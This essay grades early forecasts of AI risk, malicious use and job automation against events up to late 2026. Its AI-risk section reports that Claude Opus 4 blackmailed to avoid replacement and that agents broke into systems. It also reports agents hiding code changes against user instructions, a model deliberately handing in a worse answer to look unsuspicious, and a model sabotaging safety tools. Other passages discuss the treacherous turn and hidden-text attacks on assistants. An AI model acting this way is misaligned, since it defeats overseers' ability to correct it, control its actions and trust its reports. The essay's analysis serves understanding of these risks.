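Unsafe exploration has turned out least like the original example. A robot that learns from scratch might put a wet mop in a power socket because it doesn't know the danger, whereas a pretrained model has been trained on text about electricity. Harm from training and testing has instead come from agents that understood what they were doing. OpenAI reports that its agents compromised an internal system and caused an outage in early July, before the attack on Hugging Face.

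Anthropic's response resembles one of the remedies suggested in 2016, "trip wires" that stop an agent when it exploits a weakness. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Survival, patience and sudden jumps

Bostrom argued that an AI with almost any goal would try to survive, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. The best-known evidence comes from 2025 tests set in simulated companies. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and other misconduct in up to 96% of tests with scenarios such as its own replacement. In one run it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair.

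The blackmail may have a different cause from the one Bostrom gave. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced it to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive, and says that newer models no longer do it. A habit copied from stories should be easier to train away than one that follows from having goals at all. If Anthropic is right, some of the old warnings may have helped to cause the behaviour they warned about. But Anthropic has also described agents that protect another model or hide a code change against a user's instructions, so the wider problem of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals remains.

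At Hugging Face, some agents risked failing their own tasks, or crashed their own runs, to find out something useful to the others. This contradicts a simple version of the claim that AI systems would try to survive, but not Bostrom's version. He wrote that an AI might accept being switched off if it expected a successor to pursue the same goal. The agents may also have been acting out of habit, because OpenAI had trained them to cooperate with other agents in some settings.

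Bostrom's claim that an AI could behave well only while it is weak is the hardest to score. He used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when a cooperative AI becomes strong enough to strike. Good behaviour before then can't settle whether a turn is coming, because a sincere AI and a patient deceiver would both behave well. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is biding its time, and sincere and deceptive models would pass a test equally often, a pass leaves the chance at 10%.

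Bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour, and so far AI systems have not waited to misbehave until they could get away with it. The agents in July misbehaved on a huge scale when people could still catch them and shut them down, which a patient deceiver would avoid. In Anthropic's four hacking incidents, Claude never tried to hide what it had done.

Models have shown some of the behaviour that a treacherous turn would involve. The late version of o3 kept its promises 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so its good conduct depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward. Højmark and colleagues also cite a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*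 describes an experimental model trained in real programming environments that began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained it to. These cases are either short-term deceptions about tests or results from experimental models, and none shows an AI behaving well while it waits for power.

Bostrom also thought that the step from human-level AI to something far beyond it would probably be explosive. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 doubted this. They gave a median chance of 10% that machines would be vastly better than people at every task within two years of first outperforming them at every task. Half thought the argument for an "intelligence explosion" was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. Language models seem to have improved gradually over many releases, but that doesn't test either forecast. Both start from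 a level that AI hasn't reached, since it still folds laundry too slowly to match people.

After the Hugging Face attack, Muehlhauser, who had examined older AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, asked Claude models to assess how prescient some early documents on AI risk were. In his summary, *Superintelligence* described the problem mostly correctly and the technology mostly incorrectly. The assessments deserve little weight as scores because Muehlhauser says he hasn't vetted them, they used no fixed criteria for resolution, and he asked for them just after an event that made the warnings look good. His verdict on the technology is easy to accept, but his verdict on the problem is too generous if it includes the treacherous turn and the sudden jump.

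### What researchers made of the argument in 2016

The 2016 survey also showed respondents an excerpt in which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, briefly made the case for concern. He argued that a system which optimises some variables will often push the others to extremes. For example, a car told only to minimise travel time will drive as fast as it can, because passengers' comfort and pedestrians' safety don't affect its score.

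Grace and colleagues found that 39% of survey respondents thought the argument that AI systems might pursue the wrong goals pointed to an important problem or one of the most important in the field. Another 31% called the problem moderately important, and 30% thought it was unimportant or not a real problem. Yet 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and about 8% thought it was more valuable.

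Those answers are compatible, since a problem can be real and still too distant to work on. More respondents wanted society to give safety research in general a higher priority (48%) than a lower one (12%). Many probably thought nobody could usefully study the faults of highly advanced AI before it existed.

The next year gave some reason to doubt that. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had suggested training agents with a model that predicts people's evaluations. Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both co-wrote the paper, helped run the 2017 backflip experiment, whose method OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. Work on oversight therefore proved valuable to the whole field within about six years. It did not solve Russell's problem, because a model trained this way can also learn to get high scores from the predictor without satisfying the people whose evaluations it predicts.

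## Forecasts of malicious use

The February 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues dealt only with people or organisations that use AI to undermine someone else's security. They worried about AI that does exactly what its user wants when the user is a thief, a terrorist or a secret police force. The report left out accidents, mass unemployment and arms races. Its scope would also exclude the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because no criminal was behind them.

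The authors forecast only five years ahead, to February 2023. A co-author gave the same time limit in *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* (2019). They gave no probabilities or more precise dates, and warned that their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts". Their only figure for when AI attacks would happen came from a survey at the Black Hat security conference, where 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within twelve months. This does not mean that respondents thought such attacks were 62% likely. The authors knew of no publicly documented case of attackers using AI.

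These forecasts therefore can't be given a Brier score, but a grader can still check the reasoning behind them, see which scenarios came true, and compare the harms that came first with the ones that got the most attention.

### Why they expected more attacks

The central argument is about labour. A criminal who sends the same email to millions of people fools very few of them. Spear phishing, in which the attacker studies one person and writes a message to suit, works much better but takes hours. An attack pays if

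p × G > c

where p is the chance that it works, G is what the attacker gains and c is what it costs. Suppose each victim loses $1,000. A mass email that costs a hundredth of a cent and fools one person in a million brings in a tenth of a cent on average, so it pays. A handmade message that fools one person in 50 brings in $20, but loses money if it takes $50 of work. If software can write an equally good message for ten cents, the criminal makes $19.90 on each one and has every reason to send millions. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

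Brundage and colleagues expected three changes as a result. More attackers would carry out existing kinds of attack, including against victims who had not been worth attacking before. New attacks would appear that nobody could carry out by hand, such as steering every drone in a swarm. The typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

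The University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* quotes a concern about superhuman hacking and persuasion, and also about abilities that are "subhuman but nevertheless much more scalable than human labour". For most of the next eight years, the subhuman abilities caused nearly all the damage from malicious use.

### Nineteen scenarios

The paper lists eight digital scenarios, five physical ones and six political ones. The table combines a few that overlap. "When" is the date of the first clear malicious case, so researchers' demonstrations don't count.

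| Scenario in 2018 | What happened | When | Scale | Was AI the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored phishing and impersonation | Criminals imitate voices and faces to obtain payments | 2019 | $25 million in one case | Partly, since the fraud is old |
| Automated search for software flaws | Software makers and attackers both use it | By 2026 | Hundreds of fixes in a single update | Largely |
| More sophisticated automated hacking | AI agents break into networks | 2025 | "Marked rise" in Britain since September 2026 | Yes, for speed and cost |
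| Automated criminal chores, and choosing targets by wealth | An extortionist had AI read stolen accounts and set ransoms | 2025 | 17 organisations | Yes |
| Crowds of humanlike bots overload a service | No clear case | – | – | – |
| Sabotage of AI inside other products | Hidden text misleads AI assistants | By 2025 | Far more demonstrations than known attacks | Yes, as the target |
| Copying a company's model through its answers | Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of this | Reported in 2026 | 16 million exchanges | Yes, as the target |
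| Terrorists use commercial robots, and one attacker uses many | Drones became common weapons | Before 2018 | Millions a year in Ukraine | Mostly not |
| Unskilled people carry out skilled attacks | Chatbots gave attackers advice | 2025 | Few known cases | Unclear |
| Swarms, and attacks without a live operator | Software steers some military drones to the target | About 2024 | Limited | Partly |
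| Surveillance to suppress dissent | Police find protesters by their faces | By 2019 | Whole cities | Yes |
| Fabricated video and audio of leaders | Fake speeches and phone calls | 2022 | Many cases, little proven effect | Yes |
| Personalised disinformation for swing voters | Little evidence of use | – | – | – |
| Automated influence campaigns | States use chatbots to write and forge | By 2024 | Mostly small audiences | Partly |
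| Flooding channels with noise | Automated "news" sites | By 2024 | Millions of articles a year from one Russian network | Partly, since much is copied |
| Platforms steer what users see | Often suspected, seldom proved | – | Unknown | Unclear |

By February 2023, AI had clearly performed the task in only three rows: impersonation, surveillance and fabricated video. Most of the others came true two or three years late. By a strict standard, that is a poor result for a five-year forecast, but the forecast included a caveat that some scenarios might not be possible in time, and very few of them now seem far-fetched.

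### Fraud by voice, video and email

In March 2019 the head of a British energy company sent about €220,000 to a supplier in Hungary because he thought he heard his German boss asking for it on the phone. The company's insurer blamed voice-cloning software. The public evidence is largely the insurer's account, and a good human mimic might also have fooled him.

AI's role is much clearer in a 2024 case. An employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants were fake. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues had written that chatbots might win trust through longer conversations and "perhaps eventually" pose as another person in a video chat. The Arup fraud matches that description, though it came a year after the forecast's deadline. Brundage and colleagues were broadly right about the sequence, except that convincing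 written conversation and video arrived at almost the same time.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested the 2018 argument about labour by emailing 101 volunteers. About 12% clicked the link in a generic message, while 54% clicked in messages that an AI had researched and written. Messages from human experts also got 54%. The study measured clicks rather than financial losses, and the volunteers had agreed to take part. But the result supports the 2018 argument, because the AI matched the experts without using their time.

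### Hacking came late, then fast

In 2016, an American defence research agency held a contest for programs that attack and defend computers without human help. The winner did badly against human experts. Brundage and colleagues still expected such programs to improve, particularly through reinforcement learning, and to beat people "ultimately (though perhaps not for some time)".

For the next several years, little malicious use of AI became public. Then in August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from 17 organisations and decide how much to demand from each. That November it reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to do 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 targets. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work.

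The year since has been very different. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says attackers combine security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools search exhaustively, learn from failed attempts and cost little to run. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that criminals and states use it.

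All of this fits the first of the three changes, the spread of existing attacks. The weaknesses are old ones, such as forgotten keys, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Its annual review in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts, much as the 2018 report did, that AI probably won't change what attackers want but will very likely make them faster and more efficient.

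The evidence fits the third change less well. Brundage and colleagues expected finely targeted attacks that were hard to trace, but Martin reports that the new tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least until somebody designs quieter ones. The tools also let attackers try everything instead of choosing a target carefully.

A week after the NCSC's warning, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave evidence of a stronger capability. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with good security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Until April, no model had completed even the institute's much easier test, a small and weakly defended network.

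GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still do that about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the result doesn't show that it would always succeed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The conditions made success easier, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

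The two British findings are compatible, because the NCSC described what criminals do with cheap tools and the institute measured what the best models can do with their safeguards off. If open models catch up with the best ones within a year or so, criminals will have models that capable too.

One of the short stories in the 2018 report anticipated that delay. In it, neural networks first help large companies and Western governments find flaws in their own software. "After a year or two", gangs adopt the methods and hold older phones and household gadgets to ransom. By early November 2026, about half of the story had happened. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in one update, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit them. The NCSC's head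 added that the Linux project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. The danger is probably smaller than that number suggests, because the project counts almost any bug fix that might affect security.

### Drones with pilots

Brundage and colleagues noted that the Islamic State and Hamas had already used drones, and that drones were a threat even without AI. They thought autonomy would let one person launch many weapons at once. In one of their scenarios, a cleaning robot with a bomb inside waits in a German ministry until it recognises the finance minister.

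Nobody is known to have carried out an attack like that. In August 2018, drones with explosives went off near President Nicolás Maduro at a parade in Caracas, but people were steering them. Attack drones have since become common in war, though most still have pilots. Ukraine used 117 drones to strike Russian air bases in June 2025, and President Zelensky said each had its own operator. Some drones can now steer themselves over the last stretch of a flight if jamming cuts the signal. United Nations experts suggested that a Turkish-made weapon may have attacked fighters in Libya on its own in 2020, but they didn't establish that it was in autonomous mode.

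Drones arrived about when forecast, but autonomy arrived later than forecast and mainly in armies. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" correctly noted that robotics had improved much less than image recognition, which was perhaps a reason to be more doubtful about its ministry robot scenario.

In January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla outside a hotel in Las Vegas, and police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. The 2018 list includes unskilled people gaining skilled abilities through AI, but its example was a self-aiming rifle rather than a chatbot. The Las Vegas case is weak evidence even for the broader claim, because the man had served in the special forces and could have found similar information with a search engine.

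### Election fakes and sexual deepfakes

In 2018 a group of researchers made a much more precise forecast than any in the report. *Experts Bet on First Deepfakes Political Scandal* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018) describes their wager on whether, by the end of that year, a deepfake video of a political candidate would get more than two million views before anyone debunked it. A deepfake is a realistic fake of a real person made with a neural network. The stakes were cocktails, and those who bet against such a video won.

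Five months after the deadline, a video that made Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, sound drunk passed two million views on Facebook. Its maker had only slowed the footage down. The best match for the wager may be a video from July 2024 with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, which got over 100 million views after Elon Musk shared it. The creator had labelled it a parody, so the bettors would still have argued over whether it counted.

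Deepfakes were already hurting people by 2018, having spread on Reddit in late 2017 as face-swapped pornography. Brundage and colleagues gave them one paragraph and treated them as an early sign that people would stop believing what they see. They mentioned that the posts were clearly labelled as fictitious, but did not discuss how the videos affected the women whose faces were used.

In *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), Deeptrace, a company that tracked fake videos, counted 14,678 deepfakes online, about 96% of them pornographic. Apps that "undress" people in photographs later spread the practice to schools. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Center extrapolated from a sample, and not every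 image showed a real person without consent, but no political use of deepfakes has come close to that volume.

The order makes sense given who has to believe each fake. A sexual deepfake humiliates its victim even when everyone knows it is false. A fake of a boss has to convince one employee for an hour. A fake of a political candidate has to convince a large part of the public, despite scrutiny from rivals and journalists, and then change votes. The experts at the Oxford workshop worked on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. If the workshop had included a few people who worked with victims of stalking or consumer fraud, its list would probably have been in a different order.

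The predicted political fakes did appear. In March 2022 a clumsy video showed Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary, which Biden still won. A subtler worry, that fakes would make people doubt real recordings, came true earlier. In Gabon, many people suspected that a New Year video of their ailing president was a deepfake, and soldiers attempted a coup a week later, in January 2019. Later analysis of the video found no sign of tampering.

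### Campaigns, foreign and domestic

The November 2026 midterms were the first US election with AI-made advertising on a large scale. Nieman Lab (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*, cites a count by the journalism institute Poynter that puts spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. That implies campaigns spent less than $63,000 in 2024, so the multiple is large mainly because the starting amount was so small. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

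Many of these ads would not fit the report's definition of malicious use. Fortune (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, describes uses ranging from replacing stock footage to fabricating a monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which had no disclosure. The 2018 report described forgers who hid their identities, but political groups made the most expensive fakes and paid for them openly.

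Foreign influence campaigns have also used AI less dramatically than expected. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, 2026) reports that the Russian operation ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by locals who didn't know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, but its AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

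Most of these methods were familiar to spies in the 1970s. The Russian operation used a front organisation and planted articles to persuade people, and AI for the paperwork. It was still more successful than the five campaigns in OpenAI's first report of this kind, in May 2024, none of which seemed to have gained much of an audience by using OpenAI's models.

The scenario of personalised messages for swing voters has the least support. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots argued about politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion by less than a percentage point. Filling them with facts and claims had a much larger effect, although the most persuasive models were also less accurate. Propagandists may have little reason to collect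 people's personal data if one fact-filled argument works almost as well on everyone.

Among the political scenarios in "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (February 2018), the one about surveillance came closest to what happened. In it, a man named Avinash rants online about corruption and buys materials for a protest, and then police tell him that a computer has flagged him. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin carried a life-sized cardboard figure of a jailed activist through the Moscow metro. Police traced him within days, and in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had probably used facial recognition. But Human Rights Watch had reported in the same month the paper came out that software in the Chinese region of Xinjiang was already picking out people for police to investigate. The paper therefore deserves credit mainly for taking seriously what governments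 were already doing, and less for foresight.

### GPT-2 and the wrong kind of abuse

In February 2019, a year after the report, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. It released only the smallest version at first because it feared that people would use the full model for misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full one in November.

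This was close to a test of the report's suggestion to assess the risks of some research before publishing it. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had co-written the report, worked at OpenAI, and Brundage had joined them there.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The model could write believable news stories, and OpenAI's partners at Cornell found that readers gave them an average credibility score of nearly 7 out of 10. But a propagandist could already hire people to write short posts, and GPT-2's text drifted off topic too often for it to be used without human supervision.

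Brundage co-wrote OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which describes how customers used GPT-3, the much stronger successor to GPT-2. OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation, but the abuses it found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It also admitted that it had worried about long articles, although most influence campaigns relied on short posts.

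People in 2019 were roughly right about which abuses to expect but wrong about their order. Spam came before propaganda, and both took off only when models were good enough to follow instructions. It is harder to say whether OpenAI's staged release helped. Two Brown University graduates spent roughly $50,000 on computing to make their own copy of the full model, and published it in August 2019, before OpenAI had finished its release. At most, the staging gave people nine months to prepare for a danger that was still more than three years away.

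### What the list left out

The 2018 report has no scenario in which AI helps someone make a biological weapon. It uses biology as a comparison, because biologists have long experience with research that can both help and harm, and a biorisk specialist attended the workshop. It also cites the dispute over experiments that make germs more dangerous as a model for debating AI.

In 2018 there was little reason to forecast that AI would help people make biological weapons, since no AI could answer a scientist's questions. By 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had added special protections because they couldn't rule out that their models would help a novice make such a weapon. Making one also takes materials and manual laboratory work, so a high test score doesn't show that a model would enable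 someone to do it. Still, this is now one of the main misuse risks that the companies plan for, and a reader of the 2018 list would not have expected it.

The report discusses chatbots only as a means of deceiving people and doesn't cover harm to a chatbot's own user. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. That doesn't mean ChatGPT caused their distress, and it may have helped some of them. But bereaved families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over how their chatbots responded. The report excluded harm without malicious intent, so this omission is a limit of its scope more than a failed forecast.

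Both omissions arise because the paper describes AI as something an attacker uses against a victim, and not as a general assistant that hundreds of millions of people would confide in and ask for advice.

### Missing cases and averted ones

All of these dates depend on who was looking for misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic can describe misuse of their own models because they keep records and have staff search them. Nobody can monitor an open model on a criminal's own computer in the same way. The NCSC finds the new hacking tools easy to spot, so its figures may leave out tools that are harder to detect. People who fall for a cloned voice may be too ashamed to report it, or may never learn that the voice was artificial. A deepfake of a president makes international news within hours. These biases probably make political fakes look more common than they are and fraud look less common, which strengthens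 the case that early attention went to the wrong risk.

Reporting is also biased toward overstating malicious use, because some security companies profit from fear of AI. In the two years before 2025, much of what was reported as AI-driven crime was ordinary crime that involved a chatbot in some way.

The best case that a warning helped comes from Ukraine, whose military intelligence service publicly warned on 2 March 2022 that Russia might fake a surrender by Zelensky. A fake video of the surrender appeared two weeks later and convinced almost nobody. However, the video's poor quality and the real one Zelensky released in response the same day may also explain why it failed.

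In the 2018 report, the strongest candidate is the suggestion that companies keep powerful models on their own computers and give customers remote access. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 in 2020 and gave the ability to respond to misuse as one of its reasons. Another was charging for access, so it might well have done the same without the advice. The arrangement allowed OpenAI to ban the Russian and Iranian accounts this October. It did much less to stop the attackers that the NCSC described in November, who had turned to open models and illegal resellers.

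## Forecasts of which jobs would be automated first

Forecasts about ordinary jobs got far more attention than forecasts about crime. The most quoted figure, that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013). Frey and Osborne, an economist and a machine-learning specialist at Oxford, estimated the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations.

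Frey and Osborne's figure covered jobs that machines could do within some unspecified time, "perhaps a decade or two". Many people took it as a forecast of unemployment, although Frey and Osborne had written that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". A fair score therefore has to assess separately what AI can do, whether people in an occupation use it, and what happens to their employment and pay.

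### How Frey and Osborne got 47%

Frey and Osborne first chose 70 occupations they felt sure about. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read each job description and gave the occupation a 1 if computers could do all its tasks, assuming plenty of data, and a 0 if not. Thirty-seven occupations got a 1.

They then turned to O*NET, a US government database that rates occupations on hundreds of abilities and skills. They picked nine ratings to represent three "bottlenecks", the kinds of work they expected to resist machines for longest: handling objects in awkward places, creativity, and social skill. A program called a classifier learned how the nine ratings went with the 70 labels and used the pattern to score every occupation:

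P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

Here P is the probability that computers can do the whole job, and f is the score the classifier calculates from the nine ratings. An f of 0 gives a P of 50%, and an f of 2 gives 88%. Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a P of 70% or more as high risk, and these employed 47% of American workers.

When the classifier was trained on half of the labels, it predicted the other half well, which shows that the labels were consistent but not that they were right. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, point out that the experts labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their official job description includes giving advice. The classifier's results could also differ from the experts' labels. The experts had labelled waiters as safe, but the classifier gave them a 94% probability of automation.

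The scores don't follow Frey and Osborne's theory about bottlenecks. They expected difficult manual work to hold machines back, but their high-risk occupations required more manual dexterity than the low-risk ones, with an average rating of 36 against 22. Jobs such as roofing need skilled hands but little persuasion or originality, and the classifier seems to have given more weight to the low need for persuasion and originality than to the need for dexterity. It gave roofers a 90% probability of automation and restaurant cooks 96%. The theory that manual work would be hard to automate would have produced better forecasts for both jobs.

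The headline figure also depends heavily on the cut-off. Coelli and Borland recalculated it as 64% of jobs with a cut-off of 50%, and 31% with a cut-off of 90%.

### Why the OECD study got 9%

Three years later, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, put the share at 9%, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. They started from Frey and Osborne's scores, so their estimate was not an independent judgment of what the technology could do. They used a survey in which workers described their own tasks, estimated how those tasks related to the scores, and then calculated a score for each worker.

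Suppose that a country has 1,000 parcel clerks. A quarter of them only sort and label parcels, and the rest also deal with customers. Frey and Osborne's method gives the whole occupation one score, say 72%, which is above the 70% threshold for high risk, so all 1,000 jobs count as high risk. The other method might give the 250 sorters 90% and the 750 who deal with customers 66%. The average is still 72%, but only the 250 sorters' jobs are above the threshold, so the share of jobs at high risk is 25% instead of 100%.

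Tasks vary among workers in the same occupation. Frey and Osborne estimated a 98% probability that bookkeeping clerks' jobs could be automated, but Arntz and colleagues found that only 24% of these clerks worked without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the estimated probability was 92%, but only 4% worked without either.

That is a good argument, but it may not explain most of the gap. Coelli and Borland note that the survey sorted workers into only 39 broad groups. If the data don't distinguish parcel clerks from the managers in the same building, the estimates for both move towards the middle, and fewer workers exceed 70% even if every clerk does identical work. So 47% is probably too high, but 9% may be too low because the groups are so broad.

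Arntz and colleagues had a stronger case when they warned against reading either figure as job losses. Companies adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology also creates some jobs.

### What AI researchers expected

In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do four occupations better and more cheaply than people. They reported a 50% chance of this by 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons. AI researchers came last by a wide margin, with a median of 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 among those from Asia and about 124 among North Americans, or between 2096 and 2140.

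Respondents from Asia expected machines to take over retail sales in 10 years, compared with about 20 for those from North America. The Asian group expected this very slightly before the automation of truck driving, while the other two groups put truck driving first. All three groups put surgeons third and AI researchers fourth.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked about tasks instead of occupations. In summer 2018 they approached people at three AI conferences, and 164 completed the survey. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks that people are paid for, and expected 40% in five years and 60% in ten. A straight line between the five-year and ten-year figures gives about 52% for mid-2026.

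Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, also from 2016, was the boldest forecast about a single profession. Frey and Osborne had implied the opposite when they grouped all physicians and surgeons together and gave them a 0.4% chance of automation, among the lowest on their list.

| Occupation | Forecast | Can AI do the work in late 2026? | What happened to US employment |
|---|---|---|---|
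| Truck drivers | 79%; 2027 | Some motorway routes | Grew from about 1.6 million in 2013 to over 2 million in 2024 |
| Retail salespeople | 92%; 2031 | Advice and payment, but not the shop floor | Fell, largely because of online shopping |
| Surgeons | 0.4%; 2053 | No | No sign of a fall |
| Radiologists | 0.4%; Hinton, 2021–26 | Reads common scans well | Growing |
| Telemarketers | 99% | Largely | Halved between 2019 and 2024 |
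| Software developers | 4% | Much of the coding | Grew overall, but fewer young workers |

(The percentages are Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and the single dates come from the 2016 survey.)

The survey's truck forecast has a year left, but it will probably fail because driverless trucks work on only a few routes, and a driver's job also includes securing loads and dealing with breakdowns. The forecast for surgeons looks sensible. In 2025 a robot from Johns Hopkins University carried out a main stage of gallbladder removal on eight pig organs without human help. That is impressive, but still far from operating on a living patient who is bleeding.

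### What AI can do

Frey and Osborne expected automation to affect low-paid, less educated workers first. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues estimated that a chatbot alone could at least halve the time needed for about 15% of all tasks in the US economy without loss of quality. They put the share at roughly half once companies had built suitable software around the language model. This share, which economists call exposure, was generally higher in better-paid jobs, the reverse of the pattern Frey and Osborne expected.

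Half is close to the 52% implied by Gruetzemacher's poll, but the two can't really be compared. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked respondents what AI could do as well as a typical person, a stricter test than saving half the time. They also had no list of the tasks that people are paid for, so nobody can count how many AI can now do to that standard. The forecast is best left undecided, although 21.5% seems high for 2018, when AI could not hold a sensible conversation.

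Frey and Osborne's lowest scores have proved less accurate than their highest. They gave writers a 3.8% chance of automation, software developers 4.2%, mathematicians 4.7% and graphic designers 8.2%. AI now does a large part of the work in all four occupations, though rarely the whole job. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) cites an estimate that nearly 75% of computer programming tasks are automatable. The estimate comes from Anthropic, which sells a programming assistant.

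Frey and Osborne wrote in the same paper that large databases of code might eventually let algorithms learn to write programs to a person's specification, and that these algorithms would probably come to outperform human programmers. That is a very good description of what happened. Their classifier, which used only the nine ratings, did worse: it rated developers as safe because software development requires originality.

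"The Future of Employment" argued that creative work was safe from automation because programmers would have to state "our creative values" clearly enough to encode them. Language models learned from examples instead, so nobody had to state those values.

### Who uses it

Businesses and workers use AI far less than its abilities would allow. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day.

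The figures for employees and businesses are compatible, since large companies employ far more people than small ones and some staff use a chatbot without telling anyone. Neither is a good measure of how deeply AI has changed the work. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before.

None of the forecasts from 2013 to 2018 gave a date for this kind of adoption, so they can't be wrong about it. But anyone who read "47% at high risk" as a prediction about jobs was assuming that employers would adopt machines soon after the machines worked.

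Radiology shows why employers may not cut staff even when they adopt AI. Dhanoa and colleagues (2013) timed radiologists at three hospitals in Vancouver and found that they spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI did all the interpreting, the same staff could handle about 56% more patients (1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56). A hospital could then employ fewer radiologists or scan more people. Hinton's forecast would hold only if interpreting were nearly the whole job and the number of scans stayed about the same.

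### What happened to jobs and pay

*Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (Handel, 2022), a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, examined occupations often cited as doomed and found little evidence of dramatic trends. A summary of the study, *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs*, gives average growth of 13.9% between 2008 and 2018 for 11 such occupations, and 49.4% for interpreters and translators. Those years came before language models could translate well, so the figures show that the alarm was premature, but not necessarily wrong.

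Coelli and Borland tested Frey and Osborne's scores against employment growth. Between 2013 and 2018, employment grew by about 7.4% in high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the others. Higher scores went with slower growth, but the link mostly disappeared once Coelli and Borland accounted for whether a job was routine. The scores therefore added almost nothing to a distinction economists had been using for a decade.

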